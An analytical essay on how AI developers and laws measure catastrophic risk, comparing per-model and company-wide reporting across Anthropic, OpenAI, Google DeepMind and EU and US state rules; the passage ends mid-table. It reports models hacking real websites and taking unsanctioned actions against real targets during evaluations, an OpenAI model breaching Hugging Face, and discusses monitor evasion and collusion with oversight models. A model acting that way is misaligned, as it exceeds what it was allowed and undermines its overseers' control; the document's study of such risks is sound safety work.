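The eight pathways are ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models or undermining decisions in a major government. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system causes on purpose, for example by tampering with training data. The first two terms cover accidental misalignment.

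Anthropic then divided the harm through the eight pathways by type of misalignment. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment only in particular situations. For each type,

harm = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented |
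| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm | Low when combined with chance | Low |

thezvi describes this breakdown as an accounting identity, which is true by definition but hard to use because nobody can measure the terms. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a calculation. The breakdown is still useful for finding the weak points of the argument. Known misalignment certainly occurs, for instance, so its place in the total depends entirely on how much harm it does and how well the safeguards work.

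The breakdown also makes an inconsistency easy to spot. Total harm can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment as low, so the total could not be lower than that, as thezvi points out. It could be "very low" only if "low" meant something different for a part than for the whole.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are bad at hiding what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one were false. The claim applies to both Mythos 5 and Model 2, so if Anthropic is wrong about one model, it is probably wrong about the other.

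Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would need many attempts to cause most kinds of catastrophe, and that staff would notice at least one. Suppose monitoring catches each attempt independently with a probability of 10 percent. The chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But on average, nine attempts would go unnoticed before monitoring caught one. The argument is therefore much stronger for harms that staff can reverse than for harms that a single success makes permanent, and Anthropic treats the two separately.

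thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, because of something that had already happened. In Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. The attempts in that case were not independent draws with a 10 percent chance of detection. One oversight hid all of them at once.

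### What the August total leaves out

The policy requires the August report to cover every public model, but its total includes only two. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and is presumably included. The total still depends on the assumption, missing in February, that the company's older models add little risk.

It also leaves out Model 1, another internal model, which thezvi describes as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't expect to use Model 1 widely, so it may well add little risk. But it is a real example of a model that the policy allows Anthropic to leave out because it is no riskier than the models already covered.

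The two reports also cover different harms. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in very high-stakes situations as part of the sabotage threat, but in August it excluded honest mistakes. The February rating of very low therefore covered a broader set of harms than the August rating of low, so the risk may have increased more than the change of label suggests.

Hacking has no chapter or rating of its own in either report, because it is not one of the four threats in Anthropic's policy. Both rud.is and thezvi find this odd in the August report, since hacking incidents were the main reason the misalignment rating changed.

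### Why the misalignment rating rose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise on several models with their normal safeguards removed and internet access enabled. According to rud.is, models took unsanctioned action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the August report.

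In a later assessment of such incidents, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When the company edited a transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model still attacked. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models only ever tried to solve the exercise.

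The tests took place from 25 to 28 July, after the report's coverage date of 15 July. Under the policy, Anthropic may use such later evidence but doesn't promise that it will be complete.

Anthropic raised its rating above very low because it had become less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported very low. This change had more basis in the company's formal reasoning than rud.is suggests in calling it a precaution that the reasoning did not require. Anthropic had defined the risk as an expected value, which greater uncertainty can raise even if the most likely estimate stays the same. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the arguments are right and 1 in 100 if they are wrong. If Anthropic's confidence in them fell from 99 to 90 percent, the expected risk would rise from about 2 to about 11 in 10,000.

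The higher rating did not lead to a general slowdown in Anthropic's development, Axios reported.

### Eleven months without filters

Most coverage of the August report focused on the misalignment rating, according to The Next Web, but Anthropic also revised its February conclusion about known weapons because of the gap in its biological filters on contractor traffic. The gap began in May 2025 and lasted eleven months.

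The contractors rated and tested model outputs for outside vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, as rud.is explains. Anyone at Anthropic who checked this channel for flagged conversations would have found none, whether or not anyone had misused it.

Anthropic's February report listed real-time filters among the protections for its most capable models and rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible. That rating assumed the filters were in place, but when the report was published, they had been off for about nine months on this channel, which carried part of the traffic.

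Tests of individual models would probably not have found the gap. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways around its filters, but someone testing a model through a channel where the filters work would not discover that they are off in another channel. The model's abilities and refusals are the same in both. Since the gap was in the channel, it affected every model that contractors could reach through it, and a new model could pass all its tests and still lack the same safeguard.

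Such a gap raises the total proportionally more when the safeguard works better elsewhere. Suppose 1 percent of traffic bypasses the filters and is as likely as other traffic to involve misuse. If the filters stop 95 percent of dangerous help, the gap raises the total by about a fifth. If they stop 99.9 percent, the gap makes the total eleven times as high, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the unfiltered traffic.

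The actual harm in this case was probably small. Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorised testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic also argued that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take sustained contact over weeks. That argument is weaker than the search, because 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average about 2,660 each. Many contractors must therefore have used the models for long periods. The search may have missed misuse that the model failed to detect, and it could not include transcripts that Anthropic had not kept.

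The February report covered the whole company and still missed the problem, so a company-wide scope was not enough to reveal it. But the policy requires each risk report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one. System cards have no such requirement, so a developer that published only system cards would have had no obvious place to disclose a fault that wasn't tied to a particular model.

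thezvi discusses other faults of this kind from the August report, including agents that had access to sensitive resources and ran without monitoring or restrictions, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

### Updates on single models

Between company-wide reports, Anthropic updates its risk assessment one model at a time. The clearest example is its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had relied on the similarity between successive models as evidence that a new one was safe, but it gave this evidence less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was unusually large.

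The April update covers six pathways to catastrophe, compared with eight in February. Anthropic left out those that depend on use outside the company, because only a small group of customers had access to Mythos Preview. This is reasonable for a per-model figure, but the figure then applies only to that pattern of access. In June, after releasing Fable 5 to everyone, Anthropic again rated the alignment risk as very low and noted that general availability had opened new pathways to harm.

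A document about one model can also reveal company-wide problems. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that the errors posed no significant risk with a model of that ability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Anthropic also used those processes for other models, so the finding is relevant to the company-wide risk total.

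Anthropic published Claude Opus 5's system card in July, between its company-wide risk reports of February and August. The card's published contents list includes a section on how the model changes the analysis in the most recent risk report, which was then February's. The August report replaced February's but didn't cover Opus 5. Readers who wanted to know what Opus 5 added to the company's total therefore had to combine the card's update to the February report with the August report.

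In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated the August rating of low for alignment and automated research. The card updates the claims in the August argument, which saves work, but each update measures a change from an earlier baseline. Ten successive increases of 8 percent would more than double the risk, even if Anthropic reasonably considered each one insignificant. A full report every few months limits this drift if it recalculates the total. The policy requires the next one by mid-February 2027.

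### Outside reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk documents, including material left out of the public versions. In March 2026, it published reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, the original from 11 February and a revision Anthropic sent to METR on 3 March (METR, 2026).

Its most critical finding, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was about the February chapter on automated research. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from Opus 4.6 or any less capable model. METR had seen additional non-public material, so the problem was not simply that Anthropic hadn't published its evidence.

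METR's conclusion is about the argument, so the risk could still have been very low. But it also affects every weaker model, because their ratings depended on the rating of the featured model, Opus 4.6. If the case for Opus 4.6 was inadequate, the case for the others was too. Anthropic planned changes to the chapter, and in May METR (2026) published an updated review that took them into account.

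METR reviewed the pilot and the report on Opus 4.6, but the August report, the first to define risk as a sum across models, had no comparable review. Anthropic's policy requires one only if a report covers models that cross its threshold for automated research and has redactions serious enough to prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. It had not done so when thezvi wrote about the report and recommended that it request one next time.

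Even a full review under the policy might not test the company-wide total. Anthropic can divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, so possibly no one would assess all of it. Under the policy, Anthropic asks reviewers about the information, the reasoning, their disagreements and ways to reduce risk. It doesn't specifically ask them to check for missing systems, though a reviewer could point out omissions when judging whether the information is adequate.

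METR's *Frontier Risk Report* comes closer to an outside assessment of a whole company. METR assessed the risk that agents used inside four developers could start running without the company's knowledge or control. It looked at each company's internal use of AI over a month, whichever models that involved. The report did not cover customers or deliberate misuse, so a missing filter on contractor traffic would have been outside its scope.

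## Reports and laws built around the single model

Anthropic is unusual in publishing reports on its models as a group. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies from 2025, lists twelve developers with published rules for severe risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both base their rules on capability thresholds, which means they test what a model can do and add safeguards if it crosses a threshold.

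A company's most capable model alone determines whether the company has any model above a threshold. The number of models doesn't affect this, though it can affect the company-wide total.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical capability could create an unprecedented kind of risk. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

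OpenAI assesses a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the resulting risk. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and the protections against each. Examples of deployments that OpenAI assesses include every frontier model it plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and existing models whose conditions of use change, such as when customers can now fine-tune them. If a model is below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

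Skipping a new assessment makes sense when an existing report covers the risk. But OpenAI, like Anthropic under its policy, could add several models with the same rating and safeguards without having to assess whether they raise the company's total risk.

OpenAI's baseline also leaves out its own other models. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a deployment are sufficient, partly by considering the baseline risk from other deployments. For that baseline, OpenAI reviews only other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much a release adds to the risk from competitors' models, but it can't measure the combined risk from OpenAI's own models.

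OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The overall risk here is the risk to the world from every developer's models, which is broader than a total for OpenAI's own models, but OpenAI has to consider it only in this situation.

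The framework mainly considers combinations within one model. For example, a model with High cybersecurity capability and the ability to act for long periods without direction might get around OpenAI's monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. OpenAI also lists collusion with oversight models among the ways a model could undermine safeguards. Either could be a common cause of failure across OpenAI's models.

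### Internal use at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before the company uses it internally on a large scale. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Internal use became a more urgent problem in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A document published at release comes too late for an incident like this.

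OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs, so it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, its flagship at the time. For Astra, Sol's more capable successor, it monitors all use of tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

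These rules apply to a whole class of models, including ones the public doesn't know about, so OpenAI already has to know which of its internal systems are as capable as Sol and which of them use tools. Those records would be a good start on the inventory needed for a portfolio total, though OpenAI's published assessments still cover particular models. OpenAI also said in August that it would update the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

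### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI often reports on several models in one document or adds a model to an earlier model's card. The table lists some of its releases from July to November 2026.

| Date | Document | Models or products added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | GPT-5.6 card | Sol, Terra and Luna |
| August | GPT-5.6 update | New versions of Sol and Luna |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra card | GPT-6 Astra |
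| 22 September | Appendix to the Astra card | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | Appendix to the Astra card | dots, a set of always-on agents powered by Astra |
| 26 October | Addendum to the Astra card | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 30 October | Separate addendum | GPT-Rosalind-6, a life sciences model |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 card | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

That makes twelve models or versions in about five months, plus the agents. Some were in use at the same time. The July versions of GPT-5.6 remained in use in two products, Codex and Work, when OpenAI released the August versions. OpenAI rated the August versions separately but gave them the safeguards from the original GPT-5.6 card. A flaw in those safeguards would therefore have affected both sets.

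A card that covers several models gives each its own ratings. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and adapted the safeguards to each model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that, of the two models in the November card, Astra reached High for self-improvement and Sol did not, while both were Critical for cybersecurity. Readers can use these ratings to find the company's highest capability in each area, but can't add them up to find its overall risk.

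The same is true of models for specialised users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has sections on dangerous capabilities and on restricting access to trusted users. These help someone decide whether this model is safe enough to release. The company-wide total also depends on whether someone denied access to Rosalind could get similar help from another OpenAI model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses older models mainly for comparison. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent.

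The failure rate in the second test fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 percent for Sol to 0.21 percent for Astra. But if Astra encountered eighteen times as many attacks as Sol had, about the same number would succeed.

Readers can't easily add up the results in successive cards to get a company-wide total. OpenAI warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones unless the new tables repeat them, because its tests, graders and policies change. Even the repeated scores may come from later versions of the older models.

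OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes some safeguards for the company as a whole. Its sections follow the stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment, which suits controls that many models share. However, describing these controls does not show how much risk remains.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a model broadly, counting two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Many systems with different safeguards and uses could therefore count as a single model.

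Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. A later version needs another full assessment only if its capabilities have increased materially and the increase could undermine the reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

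Google DeepMind decides whether capabilities have increased by comparing the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may not be the version just before it. This matters when a developer makes frequent small updates. Suppose each version is 4 percent better than the one before, and a 10 percent increase requires a new assessment. Comparing each version only with its predecessor would never trigger an assessment, while comparing it with the last assessed version would trigger one at the third update, when the combined increase reaches 12.5 percent.

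The rule limits gradual drift in one model but not growth in the number of models. If a model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable. Ten models just below a threshold would all pass, even if an attacker could combine their strengths. Google DeepMind does try to test what people could build with a model and other software, and it may test models that are not at the frontier.

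For models above a misuse threshold, the company asks whether safeguards have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the proposed release to an acceptable level. It may consider whether another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards. This comparison can leave a real risk out of every company's assessment. If two companies offer equally dangerous models and an attacker could use either, each company can correctly say that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk, even though the attack might be impossible if neither model were available.

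Google DeepMind's rules for internal use depend on the threat. For misuse, it requires a safeguards review only for external releases, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders. For misalignment and automated research, the review also covers high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to build security infrastructure. Once a model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk.

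The focus on a single model fits automated research least well. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than historical rates. But the speed of progress depends on the whole laboratory, which may use many models at once. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' work, "rather than the model alone." It concludes that stealing one model's weights would therefore be less damaging, but it doesn't require an assessment of all the models together.

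OpenAI's framework has a similar threshold. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if it causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If two models each produced half of the acceleration, someone would have to decide whether either had crossed it.

Google's published framework reports follow the framework's structure. The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro gives results for that model in each risk area and compares it with earlier Gemini models. It shows whether the new model is more capable than its predecessor, but not how much risk Google's models pose together.

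### Three legal texts

The European Union, California and New York all combine documents about particular models with duties that apply to the company as a whole.

| | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For each model | Confidential report to the regulator | Public report at release | Public report at release |
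| For the company | Safety framework | Safety framework | Safety framework and a statement of ownership |
| Models the developer modifies | Usually part of the same model | New report if "substantially modified" | New report if "substantially modified" |
| Internal use | Mainly as part of a model's report | Regular summaries to the state | Regular summaries to the state |
| In force | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

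### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

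The safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes one safety framework for the company and sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report for each such model by the time it puts the model on the EU market. A signatory may, but need not, cover several models in one report if a reader could not understand the assessment of one without the others.

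A Model Report can still cover several versions of a model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, anything a developer does to its own model after the main training run is normally part of the same model's life cycle. The report must describe the versions in use and how their risks and safeguards differ. One report could therefore cover both a public version and a version with fewer refusals, although a portfolio total would count them as two systems.

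The Code also requires signatories to decide whether each kind of risk from a model is acceptable, and whether the model's "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. The overall judgment covers several threats from one model, such as hacking and biological weapons, but does not add up the same threat across models. Signatories must also consider how a model interacts with other AI systems, but as one source of that model's risk.

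Developers must update a report if they have reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Changes in how people use the model can be reason enough. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models every six months, with three exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not consider this six-month update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

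It makes sense to apply the six-month rule to the newest models, since regulators know least about them. But a model can stop being covered by the rule when a better one overtakes it, even if millions of people still use it. The developer still has a general duty to update, so it can't ignore a new danger in the older model, but it no longer has to review that model on a fixed schedule.

To count as "similarly safe or safer", a model needs a suitable reference model whose risks the developer understands and has no reason to consider unacceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways for serious harm to occur. It must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on quick tests of relevant capabilities, and have no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. A model that qualifies can also be exempt from testing by independent outside evaluators.

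This is a sensible way to avoid testing nearly identical models from scratch. But it compares only two models at a time, and a developer can use the same reference model many times, so each new model could pass while the company-wide total rose. Anthropic's February argument from its best model to all the others has the same gap.

Under the Commission's guidelines, an outside company that modifies a model with systemic risk becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the modification would need more than 10^26, which is also the threshold for a frontier model under Californian law.

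Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to that threshold. A few hundred examples can be enough to remove a model's safety training, so the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a modification changes misuse risk. The threshold spares thousands of small companies from writing reports they could not afford, but it also means that most customers' fine-tunes get no Model Report of their own. The regulator learns about them only to the extent that the original developer considers them.

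The EU rules cover internal use less directly. The Act mainly applies to models that a developer puts on the market, and may not apply to a model used only internally. A Model Report must still describe how the developer uses the model, including to build or test other models. OpenAI's own framework covers externally deployed models and only "in some cases" internal ones, for the risk that they get around oversight.

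### California's SB 53

California's law requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic information, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

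The law requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, but sets no percentage or amount of computing as a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore treat similar updates differently and both comply, provided each followed its published rule. The definition of a frontier model includes computing that a developer adds to an earlier model, but leaves some doubt about how it applies to an outside company that fine-tunes a model already above the limit. Either way, a small company would avoid the duties that apply only to large developers.

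The framework covers the whole company. In it, the developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased weights, responds to serious incidents and manages risk from internal use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk refers to the contribution of "a frontier model". It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so the legal test is based on each model's contribution, even when several products are involved.

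SB 53 comes closest to company-wide risk reporting in its rule on internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The duty covers all the frontier models a company uses internally, including those it never releases.

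These summaries are still much narrower than a company-wide total. They leave out customers' use and models below the computing threshold, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. A developer can also summarise its assessments one by one without calculating a combined risk. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework for developers with separate sections on model reports and internal-use risk reports, which keeps a company's own use of its models from being overlooked in release documents.

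The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a large developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity but had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

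The dispute was about one release, but the promise at issue concerned large-scale internal use. Such disputes also depend heavily on the company's own wording. OpenAI has since designated a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. It published this document in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore now be harder to enforce under SB 53.

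The two frameworks also define harm differently. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the Californian thresholds, which are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, so a rating under one can't simply replace a rating under the other.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The version the legislature passed that June would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments, adopted in 2026, removed the ban and replaced most of the Act with rules modelled on California's.

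From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. They will also have to send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state. They will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

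Developers must also file a statement with this office that identifies the company and its owners. This duty applies to the company rather than to each model, and it lets the regulator identify who is responsible. The statement does not show how many models the company runs. The original ban would not have produced a total either, because it would have applied to each model separately. A developer could have released ten models that each posed a reasonable risk and still complied, whatever their combined risk.

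### No requirement for a portfolio total

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, the EU Code, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't require a developer to estimate the combined catastrophic risk from everything it runs or has released. Some of them do require an assessment that covers several models or a company's internal use.

Nothing in the EU Code or the two state laws would prevent a developer from voluntarily preparing a company-wide total and using parts of it in its legal reports. The developer would have to keep the definitions separate, since the EU, California and the companies themselves count different models and different harms.

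### Proposals to regulate the company

Some researchers want the law to regulate AI companies rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They suggested that regulation could apply to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year.

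One reason is that training compute has become a less reliable sign of danger. Developers can improve a model considerably with reinforcement learning or by letting it reason for longer in use, so a law that depends on the size of a training run may miss a capable model or cover a harmless one. Developers can also stay below a per-run limit by dividing the work among many smaller training runs, which is harder to do with a limit on total spending.

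The other main reason is that important risks come from a company's conduct. Its security determines whether thieves can steal any of its models, and its management decides how much freedom unreleased models have inside the company. The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's missing biological filters both involved weaknesses in the companies' procedures, not just in the models. A regulator that looked only at release documents could have missed both.

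A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, especially by training on a larger company's outputs, and a $1 billion spending threshold would exclude it. The threshold would also cover a large company that spent billions on AI posing little catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could exempt that large company by requiring both high spending and a frontier model, but they would again face the difficulty of defining a frontier model, and the small company would still be excluded.

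Ball and Ramakrishnan's answer depends on separating which companies a law covers from what it requires of them. A law could select companies by their spending and still require them to test every important model. It could also keep a separate rule for unusually dangerous models from small developers. SB 53 already mixes company and model criteria, since its strictest duties apply only to companies with both a frontier model and high revenue.

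Regulating the company would make it easier to ask for a portfolio total, because the regulator would already oversee the whole organisation. A law would still have to require that total explicitly, since a regulator could inspect a company's security, staff and internal use of AI every year without asking for the combined risk of its models.

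## The arguments for each unit of reporting

No framework or law requires a company-wide total, so anyone who wants developers to publish one has to explain what it would add to the per-model figures. People who prefer one unit or the other disagree partly about facts and partly about what a risk report is for.

### The case for the total

The argument for reporting a total has three premises:

1. A catastrophe harms people in the same way whichever model contributed to it.
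2. A report to the public should track the harm the public faces.
3. Per-model figures don't determine that harm unless readers also know how many systems there are and how their failures are related.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The third follows from arithmetic, since six per-model figures of 1 in 10,000 are compatible with a total anywhere from 1 to 6 in 10,000. A critic could reply that this range hardly matters when one model accounts for nearly all the risk. That may often be true, but a developer can say so only after examining its other models, which is most of the work of estimating a total.

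The second premise is easier to dispute, because a report can be useful without tracking harm. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's risk reports mainly because they make the company more transparent. The reports cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way at the time. Neither benefit depends on a company-wide total. Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A total could make this worse, because outsiders can test a public model themselves but can't check a sum that includes systems they have never seen.

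The argument for a company-wide total equally supports a figure for the whole industry, because a catastrophe harms people in the same way whichever company contributed to it. Supporters of a company-wide total therefore need a further reason to limit the total to one company.

### When two developers merge

Suppose two companies each report a company-wide risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. If they merge without changing their models, safeguards or customers, the new company reports 2 in 10,000, double the figure for either old company, even though the total risk to the world hasn't changed. A small rival with careless safeguards might report a lower figure than any of them because it has few customers.

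The new figure is still correct, because the merged company does control twice as much risk and the sum of all companies' totals hasn't changed. To judge how careful a company is, readers would need to adjust its total for size, for example by comparing risk per unit of use. Per-model figures have a similar weakness, since a developer can lower them by splitting one model's traffic between two names.

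A real merger would probably also change the risk. If the two companies moved all their models onto one set of filters, a single flaw could disable protections that used to fail separately. Choosing the better of their two sets might, however, lower the risk from half of the models. The new company's total could reflect both effects only if someone recalculated it instead of adding the two old numbers.

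The best reason to report risk for each company, rather than for the whole industry, is that a company can act on the result. Its managers choose the safeguards, decide who gets access and know which models their staff use, and nobody has that control over the industry. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems for "each company as an entity" and then combine the results into an assessment of the industry. This argument for company-wide totals assumes that a report should help someone make decisions, and the argument for per-model figures starts from the same assumption.

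### The case for the single model

This argument has four premises:

1. A risk report should serve a decision.
2. The main decision is whether to release a model.
3. The evidence comes from tests of that model.
4. People can assign blame and correct faults only if they can name the source.

The second premise holds for many products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and run clinical trials of medicines before selling them, because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can cause harm before any customer has access to it, because someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during safety testing, which is supposed to inform the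 release decision.

METR considers testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient, and doesn't want developers to give it up. This supports a weaker version of the premise, that release is one of several decisions that matter. A developer also decides whether to let a model work on the company's own code, whether to run filters on a particular channel, and when to retire a model. A report tied to releases can easily miss all three decisions.

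Even the first premise is open to question, because a report that can block a release gives its writers a reason to play down the risk. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, saw it as an advantage that a risk report can't block anything. thezvi agrees that this makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete, but strongly objects that the policy has no other gate before release. These views are compatible, since a developer could require a strict assessment of each model before release and separately publish a total that has no direct effect on any release.

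The fourth premise has practical appeal for regulators, who need to know what a rule covers. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that the computing power used to train a model is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. A regulator can use it to pick out a model without first settling what counts as a system. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect this to get harder. They ask, for example, whether to count the computing used to produce synthetic training data, and whether to count computing twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point.

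They also describe faults that don't come from a model, such as a spy stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Investigators still need a named source in these cases, but it would be a security team or a hiring procedure. The premise is therefore a good reason to break a total down into its causes, some of which are models, but not to report only on models.

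Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The comparison fits hosted models, because the developer can weaken their filters at any time. It fits published weights less well, because the developer can no longer change them. Assessing a single model is therefore more useful for an open-weight release than for a hosted service, provided the assessment considers what users could do to the model.

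### Retiring an old model

Retiring a model is a good test of both units of reporting, because it changes the developer's risk without a new release. Suppose a developer has an old model with 1 million users and a newer, more capable one with 4 million, and each model's risk is proportional to its number of users. The developer then retires the old model, and all its users move to the newer one.

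| Per year, in units of 1 in 10,000 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
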